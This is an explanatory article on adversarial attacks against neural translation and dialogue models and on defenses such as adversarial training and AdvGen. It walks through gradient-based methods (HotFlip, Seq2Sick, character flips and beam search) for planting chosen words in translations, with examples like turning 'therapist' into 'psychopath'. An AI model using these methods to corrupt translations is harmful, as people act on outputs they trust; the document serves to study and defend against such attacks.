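# Adversarial training and robust decoding as defenses against targeted attacks on translation and dialogue models

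## Translation and dialogue models and the difference between noise and a targeted attack

Machine translation systems and many dialogue systems are sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one text with an encoder and write another, word by word, with a decoder. A small change to the input, sometimes to a single letter, can cause a serious error in the output. Some defenses that researchers proposed between 2018 and 2022 train the model on altered inputs (adversarial training), while others change how the model's output is chosen (robust decoding). The value of a defense depends partly on which errors it prevents, since some do far more harm than others.

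A case from October 2017 shows the difference between noise and a targeted attack. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted on Facebook a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police released the man a few hours later. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, attributed the error to a one-letter difference between two colloquial phrases, but the cause is not settled. Readers of *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, offered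 several rival explanations, including an obscure dictionary sense of the Arabic verb.

Nobody had tampered with the caption, but Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) began their study of deliberate attacks, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, with the arrest. They remarked that "attack them" is a much worse translation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle" would be. Readers would dismiss "fish bicycle" as nonsense, but the police acted on "attack them" because it read like something a person might write.

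### How the models learn and how they write

The encoder turns the input text x into a set of vectors. The decoder uses these vectors and the output words so far to compute the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. (Current systems often use pieces of words, which "word" also covers here.) The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditioned on the input and the words before it.

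Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained their translation model to maximize the average log probability of the correct translation given the source sentence. This is equivalent to minimizing the loss L(x, y) = −log P(y | x), which is a sum over the words of the translation. A correct word to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The training data usually contain one reference translation per sentence, which the loss treats as the correct one (University of Toronto lecture slides, 2026), so other good translations get no credit.

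During training, the decoder input at each step is the preceding words of the reference rather than the model's own guesses. This practice is called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Once the model is in use, there is no reference, so the decoder input is whatever the model has already written, and an early wrong word affects every later choice.

A decoding method chooses the output words using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, but it can miss the most probable sentence, as a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin shows. Suppose the first word is "yes" with probability 0.5 or "ok" with probability 0.4. The most probable next word has probability 0.4 after "yes" and 0.7 after "ok". Greedy decoding starts with "yes" and ends with a sequence of probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, while "ok ok" has probability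 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Beam search avoids this particular mistake by keeping the k best partial outputs at every step; translation systems generally use a k between 5 and 10. Sampling draws each next word at random according to its probability, so the same input can give different outputs. An attack's success therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities. An input that makes a sentence fairly likely may still never produce it under beam search, and may produce it occasionally under sampling.

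Dialogue models work the same way, taking the conversation so far as input and producing a reply as output. But there is no single correct output, since many quite different replies suit the same remark.

### What BLEU and chrF measure

Researchers usually score translations by their overlap with a human reference. BLEU computes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares over the whole test set, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. chrF compares runs of characters and combines precision, the share of the output's runs found in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's runs found in the output. Recall usually gets twice the weight of precision. Against the reference "witness for the past", with runs of at most two characters, "witness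 of the past" has a chrF score of 0.86 and "past witness" has a score of 0.62.

chrF tracks human opinion somewhat better. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, asked annotators to rate how far attacked sentences kept their meaning. On the French inputs, chrF correlated with the ratings at 0.59 and BLEU at 0.42; on the English outputs the figures were 0.50 and 0.36. None of these is high.

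Both scores also fail to account for which word is wrong, so a defense can keep BLEU high while the attacker still gets the word he wanted. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters keep an assembly in order. Its German translation has nine words. If *hilft* (helps) is replaced with *verhaftet* (arrests), the policeman arrests the protesters, but eight of the nine words still match the original translation, along with six of eight pairs, five of seven triples and four of six runs of four. That gives a BLEU score of about 75 out of 100. For comparison, the undefended French-to-English model of Ebrahimi and colleagues scored 37.5 against human references on unattacked sentences.

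### Noise and three kinds of attack

Noise is any change to the input made without the model in mind, such as hitting a neighboring key or a common misspelling. An attacker chooses the change to reach a goal, which can be written as a loss to maximize or minimize. In the table, x′ is the changed input, and L(x′, w) is the loss on a single word w.

| Alteration | Objective | What counts as success |
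|---|---|---|
| Noise | none | nothing; the output may get worse by chance |
| Untargeted attack | raise L(x′, y), the loss on the correct output | any worse output |
| Controlled attack | raise L(x′, w) for a word w in the original output | w disappears |
| Targeted attack | lower L(x′, w*) for a chosen word, or L(x′, y*) for a chosen sentence | the chosen word or sentence appears |

Ebrahimi and colleagues defined the controlled attack and the single-word version of the targeted attack for translation. In one targeted example, misspelling the German word *Psychotherapeut* as *Psy6hothearpeiut* changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English output. They counted an attack as successful only if the chosen word appeared and the rest of the translation was preserved, which they checked by comparing the result with an ideal output in which only that word had changed.

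Their experiments give a good reason to put little weight on untargeted scores. They altered every word of the input once, either at random or with the edit that the model's gradients ranked as most damaging. Random character replacements reduced BLEU on French input to 7.0, and gradient-chosen ones reduced it to 4.3. When the edits swapped adjacent letters in German, random ones did slightly more damage than chosen ones. The model was so brittle that almost any edits badly damaged its translations. Gradients made a larger difference when the attack had a specific goal. To remove one particular word from the translation of a French sentence, the gradient-based attacker needed 1.9 character changes on average, while the random attacker needed 7.7. Making a chosen word appear in the translation was harder still, and the success rate for the model's hundredth most likely word was less than a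 tenth of the rate for its second most likely.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses this division in its survey of the field. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model and tries it on another.

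An attack reveals a fault in the model only if the altered input still means what the original meant. If someone changes German *nacht* (night) to *nackt* (naked) and the output contains "nude", the model has translated correctly. Michel and colleagues test for this by adding the similarity of the two inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the relative loss of quality in the output. A sum above 1 means that the attack destroyed more meaning in the output than in the input. This requirement is especially hard for targeted attacks to meet, and later work found many reported successes to be invalid. In dialogue research, the corresponding sentence-level goal is to find a trigger, which is an input, or part of one, that causes a malicious reply.

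### Ranking replacement words by the gradient

Trying every possible edit takes a lot of computation. A ten-word sentence and a vocabulary of 40,000 words allow about 400,000 single-word substitutions, each needing its own run of the model. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) avoided this by estimating the effect of each edit from one forward and one backward pass. They built the method to change characters in a text classifier's input. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the predicted topic from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

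The version for words uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its vocabulary. The gradient g of the loss at one input position tells how fast the loss rises as each number in that word's embedding rises. If the present word has embedding v and a candidate has embedding v′, the estimated change in the loss is

(v′ − v) · g

that is, the difference in each coordinate times the gradient in that coordinate, summed. Take invented embeddings of two numbers, a present word at (1, 2) and a gradient of (0.5, −1):

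| Candidate | Embedding | Difference | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | +0.5 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | +1.0 |
| C | (0, 3) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 |

If the gradient is for the loss on the correct output, an untargeted attacker picks B. A targeted attacker instead computes the gradient of the loss on a chosen word and picks the edit with the largest predicted fall in that loss, which would be C if the numbers were the same. To make several edits, the attacker can apply the best one, recompute the gradient and repeat, or keep a beam of promising partial edits.

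The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, which is a good approximation for tiny steps. Pixels in an image can change by tiny amounts, but a word's nearest alternative may lie far away in the embedding space. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou compared estimated and true changes in loss for character edits on German sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.61. That is accurate enough to produce a shortlist of edits, which an attacker can then test on the model itself. Michel and colleagues also tried restricting replacements to a word's ten nearest neighbors, partly to preserve the meaning and partly because the estimate is more reliable over short distances.

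### Seq2Sick

Targeted attacks on these models are usually compared with the keyword attack of Cheng and colleagues. The attacker chooses one or more words, and the attack succeeds if all of them appear anywhere in the output. For each keyword, the loss measures how far its score falls below the highest score of any other word, at the output position where that gap is smallest. Once one keyword has taken a position, the loss for the others uses only the remaining positions.

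The search moves the input embeddings along the gradient and, after every step, replaces them with the nearest embeddings of real words. A penalty keeps most words unchanged. When the search switched to the nearest real words only at the end, all 100 attempts on a set of news sentences failed.

The reported success rate of 84 to 100% covers both attacks with one or two keywords and a separate attack that requires the output to differ from the original at every position. Across news summarization and English-to-German translation, keyword attacks alone succeeded 99.6 to 100% of the time with one keyword and 87.6 to 96.5% with two. With three keywords, success fell to about 40% in summarization and 70% in translation.

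These rates should be discounted somewhat. To plant two keywords in a translation, the attack changed an average of 4.0 words, about a third of the average English test sentence (11.5 words). In a published example with the target *Hund sitzt* ("dog sits"), the altered English input contains the word "dog", so *Hund* is the correct translation. The attacked models were also older recurrent networks. Against a transformer, now the standard design for translation, the one-keyword attack did 17% worse. Placing a keyword anywhere in the output is also a looser goal than replacing one given word and leaving the rest unchanged.

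Cheng and colleagues note that forcing a model to output a particular sentence is harder, and that some sentences may be impossible for a model to generate. A high success rate at forcing keywords into the output is therefore poor evidence that an attacker can dictate a complete translation. A single keyword can still do a lot of harm, as the example of the policeman and the protesters shows.

### Training against the worst allowed edit

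Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems. They worked with images. For text, let θ stand for the model's parameters and S(x) for the set of inputs that the attacker can reach from x within a perturbation budget, say three replaced words. Training then looks for

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(x′, y; θ) ]

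The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the allowed edit that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the model learns to give the correct output for the input with that edit. If the loss is nearly zero even at the true maximum, no allowed edit can make the model give a wrong output.

Adversarial training for text only approximates the worst-case attack, because searching every combination of edits at every training step is infeasible. The usual method takes the top few substitutions from a single gradient computation. Many systems also mix clean and altered inputs. Michel and colleagues, for example, use the loss (1 − α) L(x, y) + α L(x′, y), where α sets the weight of the altered sentence. In the *HotFlip* experiments, adversarial training cut the attacker's success rate against a news classifier from 98% to 69%. The remaining attacks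 succeeded mainly because training had used quick one-step edits, while the attacker used a beam search at test time.

A second gap, which matters more for targeted attacks, is that the objective includes only the correct output y and no output that an attacker might want. A perfect solution would still protect against those outputs, because if the correct sentence keeps more than half the probability under every allowed edit, no other sentence can be more probable. Translation models seldom come near that. A model that gives a probability of 0.8 to each of twenty correct words gives the whole sentence only about 0.01, and the other 0.99 is spread over every other possible output, including both good and bad translations. A lower loss on altered inputs is therefore some evidence that a model resists targeted attacks, but how well it resists them has to be measured with targeted attacks.

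### Four questions for every defense

Most work on defenses has been on image classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense are soon shown to be wrong. A common cause is testing the defense with an attack that does not take it into account. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call for testing with an adaptive attack, which the adversary constructs after the defense is fully specified and with knowledge of it. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses despite earlier attempts to test them with adaptive attacks.

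Replaying old attack inputs against a newly defended model is a much weaker test than computing new attacks on that model. In image experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a defended network kept 64% accuracy on small color photographs against attacks transferred from another network, but 46% against the strongest attack computed on the network itself.

The evidence for any defense of a translation or dialogue model then turns on four questions.

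1. What did the attacker want: worse output, a missing word, a chosen word or a chosen sentence?
2. What could the attacker change, how much of it, and with what access to the model?
3. Did the researchers recompute the attack against the defended model, or reuse inputs built for another one?
4. How often did the attacker still reach the stated goal? A BLEU score cannot answer this, and a large relative drop may still leave a working input for someone who can keep trying.

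## Training translation models on character edits

The most direct way to prepare a translation model for misspelled input is to misspell its training data and keep the correct translations. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, did this with random, keyboard and human errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues then used the model's gradients to choose the errors, and Michel and colleagues asked which errors leave the original translation valid. All three groups used the same collection of TED talks, translated into English from French, German and Czech, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

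### Random, keyboard and human misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk altered words in five ways.

| Noise | Change to each word | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | two neighboring inner letters trade places | nosie |
| Middle scramble | all letters except the first and last take a random order | nisoe |
| Full scramble | all letters take a random order | iones |
| Keyboard | one letter becomes a neighboring key | noide |
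| Natural | a recorded human error replaces the word | (depends on the records) |

The human errors came from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners. Not every word has a recorded error, so this noise affected about 40% of the words in the French and German test sets and 51% in the Czech set.

Their main model reads each word through a convolutional network, a set of filters that respond to short runs of letters. It scored 42.5 BLEU on clean French, but only 8.3 with one keyboard typo per word and 17.4 with human errors. Google Translate fell from 43.3 to 16.7 on French with human errors, and Google's spelling corrections raised its score only to 21.4. In Czech, the corrections made the translations slightly worse.

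Belinkov and Bisk then trained new copies of the model on noisy text, one for each kind of noise and others for mixtures. The table gives some of their BLEU scores for French.

| Trained on | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
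| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scramble, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each copy of the model handled the noise it was trained on well and most other noise badly. Training on full scrambles also protected against swaps, because a swap is a mild scramble, but training on swaps gave almost no protection against scrambles. Scramble training made the model worse at handling keyboard typos than training without noise did (3.1 against 8.3).

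A possible reason is that the model learned to treat a word as an unordered bag of letters. After scramble training, each filter gave nearly the same weight to every letter position it read. Belinkov and Bisk had also built a model that ignores letter order by design, averaging the letters of each word. Scrambling has no effect on it, but it scored only 4.3 on French with keyboard typos, which replace a correct letter with a wrong one.

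Training on a mixture of three kinds of noise helped against all three but lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 BLEU. The mixture had to include human errors, because no model trained only on artificial noise scored above 18.7 BLEU on French with human errors, barely better than the model trained on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors and found that 34% were phonetic spellings and 32% were missing letters. None of their artificial noises was designed to produce either kind.

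Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result by including deleted and inserted letters in the training noise. They left 60% of the words unchanged and applied deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps to 10% each, drawing new errors on every pass through the data. On German text with as many human errors as the records allowed, BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. The score on clean text fell by only 0.7. Deletions helped most. Removing them from the mixture lowered the score by 8.4, while removing swaps lowered it by 0.3. They think deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which forces the filters to tolerate letters in unexpected places.

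The gain did not extend to Reddit posts, where scores rose or fell by half a point. Odd spellings there are often abbreviations, such as *catho* for *catholique*, that differ too much from the standard word for one random edit to produce them.

### Four edits as sums of letter flips

Nobody chose the errors in these tests to hurt a particular model. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model of nearly the same design with errors that the gradient had ranked. Their input has one slot per letter of the alphabet at every position, with a 1 in the slot of the letter that is there and 0 in the others. Flipping letter a to letter b moves the 1 from one slot to another, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

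∂L/∂x(b) − ∂L/∂x(a)

The other edits are combinations of flips. Ebrahimi (2018), in *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, a doctoral dissertation, writes out the sums.

| Edit | Example | Flips whose estimates are added |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | cat → cut | a→u |
| Swap | cat → act | c→a, a→c |
| Insert | cat → chat | a→h, t→a, blank→t |
| Delete | chat → cat | h→a, a→t, t→blank |

The attacker can therefore rank all four types of edit from the same gradients. An insertion near the start of a long word shifts every later letter, so its estimate is the sum of many flips, each with its own approximation error. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried rescaling the estimates to account for edit size, but this made little difference.

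Three attacks combine the edits in different ways. The one-shot attack gives every word its own best edit, using a single set of gradients. This takes little compute but doesn't account for how the edits affect one another. The greedy attack makes one edit at a time and computes fresh gradients for each. Beam search keeps five partly edited texts at each step, ranking them by the true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit. The greedy and beam attacks could change up to 20% of the characters, although the greedy attack usually needed far fewer.

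Ebrahimi and colleagues used greedy search for controlled attacks and beam search for targeted ones. They used the one-shot attack for adversarial training and for testing the resulting models.

### Removing a word and planting one

To check that the rest of a translation survived a controlled or targeted attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a ratio of two BLEU scores. Let T be the original translation, T_adv the translation after the attack, and T_p the perfect result for the attacker, which is T with only the one word changed. The attack succeeds if

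BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ t

for a threshold t between 0 and 1. The division is needed because even a perfect attack scores below 100. In the nine-word German sentence about the policeman, replacing *hilft* with *verhaftet* and nothing else gives a BLEU score of 75. If the attack also spoils the word at the far end of the sentence, the score is 61 and the ratio is 0.81. That counts as a success at a threshold of 0.8 and a failure at 0.9.

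The published examples vary a lot in quality. Changing *Feministin* to *FbeminisMin* turned "a safe feminist" into "a safe ruin" and left the other words unchanged, for a ratio of 1.00. Changing *verdammt* to *öberdammt* removed "damn" from another translation but also rewrote the end of the sentence, for a ratio of 0.52. In an example from the dissertation, edits to two words turned autism from a "very rare suffering" into a "very common suffering". Ebrahimi suggests that such precise changes are possible because of attention, the part of the model that links each output word to particular input words. As a result, an error in one input word often affects just one output word.

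A controlled attack on French that used gradients took about 2,300 queries to the model on average, compared with 8,900 for random edits. The running times were similar, however, because sorting the gradients took extra time.

Most of the 49,000 to 69,000 words in the output vocabulary are out of reach for any given sentence, so Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the target words for their attacks from the model's own rankings. They tried to make the model output the word it had ranked nth at a given position. For the second most likely word, the success rates they plotted are no higher than about half in any of the three languages, even at lenient thresholds. For the hundredth, success drops more than tenfold, to below one in twenty.

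In their one published success at rank 100, the attack changed the translation from "competition" to "throwaway planet" by replacing *Wettbewerb* with *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt*. No German reader would recover the original word from that string. It is much easier to make the model output its second choice for a word, but many of these changes do no harm, as when one attack changed "system" to "scheme".

So even with full access to an undefended model, this attacker could rarely force a freely chosen word into the output. The true success rates may be even lower, since Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* that the usual test settings largely overestimate the success of targeted attacks. The more realistic danger was a harmful word that already had a high probability under the model, and a useful defense would have to stop those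 attacks.

### Training on the attacker's edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues defended the model by attacking it throughout its training. For every batch of sentences, they used gradients to choose one edit for each word, then trained on the edited and clean sentences together. They drew the type of edit (flip, insert, delete or swap) according to how often it occurs in human misspellings. The four types account for 70% of the recorded errors in French, 80% in German and 64% in Czech. Training took three times as long as usual. The model needed the clean sentences to translate clean text properly, although work on images had suggested that altered examples alone might be enough.

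They compared this model with several others. One was trained on the same four edits chosen at random, and another on Belinkov and Bisk's best mixture of scrambled, keyboard and human errors. An ensemble model was trained half on white-box edits and half on scrambled and human errors. The BLEU scores for French to English were as follows.

| Trained on | Clean | Natural | Keyboard | Full scramble | Four edits, random | Four edits, white-box |
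|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Scramble, keyboard and natural | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Four edits, random | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Four edits, white-box | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Under the white-box attack, the undefended model scored 5.36 and the model trained on mixed noise scored only 7.08. White-box training raised the score to 31.94, only about 5 points below the same model's score on clean text. The ensemble scored about 2 points lower than the white-box-trained model under this attack but handled scrambled and human errors much better. Neither model lost much on clean text, where the ensemble scored slightly above the undefended model. The pattern was the same for German and Czech, where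 white-box training raised the score under attack from 5.50 to 26.51 and from 5.93 to 19.42, respectively.

On random edits, the model trained on random edits scored 32.62 and the white-box-trained model scored 32.72, so a noise test would rate the two as equally robust. On edits chosen using the gradient, they scored 13.60 and 31.94. The gap between random and gradient-chosen edits appeared only after the model had learned to cope with noise, because the undefended model fails on almost any edit.

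Part of that gap may come from how Ebrahimi and colleagues set up the test. They applied the white-box edits to text that already contained the training noise for the models trained only on noise, but to clean text for the undefended, white-box-trained and ensemble models. They considered this the fairer comparison because each model then starts from the kind of text it was trained on. But it also means the noise-trained models often had to translate words with two errors where the other models had only one. The scores of 7.08 and 13.60 would probably be higher on text that started clean, but the table doesn't show by how much.

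The larger problem is that every attack in this evaluation was untargeted and one-shot. Ebrahimi and colleagues had argued that untargeted damage is a poor test on models this brittle and that researchers should use attacks with a goal. Yet they never ran their controlled or targeted attacks against the models they had defended, and the dissertation contains the same table of BLEU scores. It is therefore unknown how often an attacker could still turn "therapist" into "psychopath" after white-box training.

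Adversarial training should give some protection against targeted attacks, because if the correct word keeps a high probability after an edit, the second most likely word is less likely to overtake it. But the training attack made one edit per word, while the targeted attacks concentrated their edits on one or two words, as in *Psy6hothearpeiut*, so the defended model saw few words this badly damaged in training. The test also used the same quick attack as training. Beam search attacks still succeeded 69% of the time against the earlier news classifier, which was also trained on one-step edits. The score of 31.94 is best read as the result against a weak attacker with full access to the model. Rerunning the beam search on the defended model and counting the planted words would have shown whether the training protects against targeted attacks.

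### Edits that change the meaning

Adversarial training can pair a misspelled sentence with the original's translation, but if an edit changes the sentence's meaning, the model learns a wrong translation. Michel and colleagues compared three kinds of edits chosen using gradients on sentences such as *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?").

| Edit | Result | Meaning of the new first word |
|---|---|---|
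| Any word from the vocabulary | *construisant faire cela ?* | building |
| One of the ten nearest words in the embedding space | *interrogez faire cela ?* | interrogate |
| Swapped letters | *Puorquoi faire cela ?* | why, misspelled |

A model trained on the unconstrained edit learns to translate *construisant* as "why". Even a nearby word in the embedding space, such as *interrogez*, can differ in meaning. Under the stricter rule for character swaps, the result must be outside the model's vocabulary. If no swap of inner letters achieves that, the procedure repeats the word's last letter until the result is outside the vocabulary.

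Their test for a valid attack, in which input similarity and relative output loss must add up to more than 1, measures both with chrF. With s for chrF on a scale from 0 to 1, y for the reference, and y_M and y′_M for the model's translations before and after the attack, the relative loss is

d = [ s(y, y_M) − s(y, y′_M) ] / s(y, y_M)

or zero if the translation did not get worse. Dividing by the original score makes easy and hard language pairs comparable. In one successful attack, swaps in a French sentence about lawsuits left an input similarity of 0.81, while the English output shrank to the two French words *de plus*. The relative loss was 0.84 and the sum 1.65, well above the threshold of 1.

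However, character overlap is a crude measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing. *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969* is still readable as "It was in July 1969", but it scores only 0.54 for similarity to the correctly spelled sentence.

The criterion changes the ranking of the attacks. Against a recurrent model translating German, three unconstrained substitutions and three swaps caused nearly the same relative loss, 0.26 and 0.25. But input similarity was 0.84 after the swaps and only 0.72 after the substitutions. Adding loss and similarity gives 1.09 for the swaps and 0.98 for the substitutions, so on average the unconstrained attack harmed the input slightly more than the output. Some of the apparent damage occurred because the edits had changed the meaning of the sentence the model was translating.

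Michel and colleagues then trained this model on each kind of edit, altering three words per sentence, and attacked the resulting models with swaps. They used two values for α, the weight of the altered sentences in the training loss. At 1.0 the model trains only on altered sentences, and at 0.5 the clean and altered versions count equally. These are the German results.

| Trained on | α | chrF lost under swap attacks (%) | Clean chrF | Clean BLEU |
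|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | – | 24.94 | 49.30 | 28.61 |
| Unconstrained substitutions | 1.0 | 26.24 | 46.15 | 27.06 |
| Unconstrained substitutions | 0.5 | 27.26 | 48.60 | 28.30 |
| Swaps | 1.0 | 17.19 | 48.85 | 28.45 |
| Swaps | 0.5 | 20.24 | 49.14 | 28.66 |

Training on swaps cut the damage by about a third, from 24.94% to 17.19%. Training on unconstrained substitutions did not reduce the damage, which was 26.24%. The same pattern held for French and Czech.

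Training only on unconstrained edits lowered chrF on clean text by 3.2 points, while training only on swaps lowered it by 0.5. Michel and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the false pairs. Most of that loss disappeared at α = 0.5, when the model also saw every original sentence with its proper translation, which supports their explanation.

False pairs convincingly explain the loss on clean text, but perhaps not the whole failure against swaps. Unconstrained substitutions come from the model's 40,000-word vocabulary, whereas a swap always produces a string outside it. The model works with whole words and represents every unknown string by the same placeholder. A model trained on substitutions would have had little practice with that placeholder, unlike one trained on swaps.

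The swap-trained model may thus have learned to translate sentences despite an unknown word, rather than to recognize words with swapped letters. Michel and colleagues liken training only on altered sentences to word dropout, which blanks out random words during training. If the model did learn this, the protection should extend to any misspelling that produces an unknown word, but it may not help models that take letters or pieces of words as input. They ran the training experiment only on the whole-word model.

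Michel and colleagues also measured robustness only against swap attacks, so they leave open whether training on unconstrained substitutions helps against attacks of the same kind. Their evaluation also omits targeted attacks, although they explain how their criterion could cover them. The output score would check that the planted keyword is present, and the input score would check that neither the keyword nor its translation is in the altered input. This would disqualify the *Seq2Sick* example in which *Hund* appears because the attacker had written "dog".

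### Where the protection carried over

In both experiments, training protected a model against the kinds of edits it included but did little against others. White-box training on flips, insertions, deletions and swaps also protected against random edits of the same types and against keyboard typos, which are flips to a neighboring key. Against fully scrambled words, it raised the French score only from 4.75 to 7.78. Within one family of edits, training on the harder version protected against the easier one, but training on random edits did not prepare a model for edits chosen using the gradient.

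Michel and colleagues found that training on unconstrained substitutions did not help against letter swaps, even though unconstrained substitution gives the attacker far more options. For protection to carry over, the training edits apparently have to be similar to the attacker's edits as the model processes them, and they have to leave the original translation correct.

Training on one kind of error can also make another kind more damaging. Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated Belinkov and Bisk's scramble training and again found that it lowered scores on keyboard typos, from 12.12 to 8.31 in French, 10.36 to 6.59 in German and 9.49 to 7.26 in Czech. A defender who tests only on the training noise would miss this weakness, which an attacker could find by trying several kinds of edit.

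*Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) found that models trained on attacks in one translation direction also improved in others, though less for character-level noise than for word-level noise. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that large language models, too, respond differently to typos modeled on human mistakes than to random ones.

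Large models have become much less sensitive to random typing errors without being trained on character edits. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, estimated how many points of COMET, a learned score of translation quality, a system would lose if every input word contained a character swap. For English to French, the loss was 71 points for a conventional model trained on one language pair, 22 for NLLB, a model covering 202 languages, and 4 for GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. None of the open models they tested had used any technique designed for robustness. Two of the multilingual models had about 1.2 billion parameters each, but one held up well and the other did nearly as badly as the conventional model, so size alone does not explain the change.

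These tests contain no attacker, so they provide little evidence about edits chosen to plant a word in the translation. Peters and Martins did find, however, that NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent text as the noise increased and the translations got worse. Readers are less likely to notice such errors than the gibberish that older systems produced.

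## Doubly adversarial inputs for translation models

Correctly spelled words can also disrupt a translation model. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, replaced one word in each sentence of a test set with a synonym, and 69.74% of the translations changed. In one Chinese example, *bupa* and *buwei* both mean "not be afraid of". The model translated the sentence with *bupa* as "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI", but its translation of the version with *buwei* did not mention difficulties.

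Their remedy was to train the model on sentences with randomly replaced words. A year later, their first author, Yong Cheng (not the Cheng of *Seq2Sick*), and two colleagues at Google published a method that uses the gradient to choose the replacements and also puts wrong words into the decoder input.

### Adversarial stability training

The 2018 method makes an altered copy x′ of each training sentence x. The lexical version replaces a fifth of the words in x with random words from the vocabulary, favoring those with similar embeddings. The feature version adds a little random noise to every word embedding instead. Training combines three losses: the ordinary loss on x and its translation y, the loss on x′ with the same y, and a loss from a discriminator, a small network that reads the encoder's vectors and guesses whether the encoder was given x or x′. The discriminator learns to guess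 well while the encoder learns to make it fail, which pushes the encoder toward producing the same vectors for both sentences. By the end of training, the discriminator gave each a probability of about 0.5.

The word "adversarial" in the method's name refers to this contest between encoder and discriminator. The method involves no attacker, and it samples alterations without regard to which ones would hurt the model.

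On Chinese-to-English news, the lexical version raised BLEU on unaltered text from 41.38 to 43.57, and the feature version raised it to 44.44. With five random words replaced per sentence, the lexical version did better, scoring 30.42 against 24.57 for the feature version and 21.03 for the untreated model. As with character edits, a model performed best on the kind of change it had trained on. Cheng, Tu and colleagues also tested random deletions and swaps of neighboring words, and both versions gained less on these. Most of the lexical version's gain on clean text came from the training loss on altered sentences. Adding that loss alone gave 42.93, while adding the discriminator alone gave 41.91.

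### How AdvGen alters a sentence

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, replaced words in the source sentence with others likely to raise the model's loss. Their algorithm, AdvGen, has white-box access to the model during training.

1. Draw the positions to change. A ratio γ fixes their share of the sentence and so serves as the perturbation budget. For Chinese to English it was a quarter of the source words, with every position equally likely.
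2. List the candidates. A bidirectional language model, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, supplies the ten most probable words for each position. AdvGen removes the original word if it is among them.
3. Compute the gradient g of the translation loss −log P(y | x) with respect to the original word's embedding.
4. Pick the candidate whose shift in embedding space points most nearly in the direction of the gradient.

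With e(w) for the embedding of word w, the last step is

x′ᵢ = the candidate w with the largest cos( e(w) − e(xᵢ), g )

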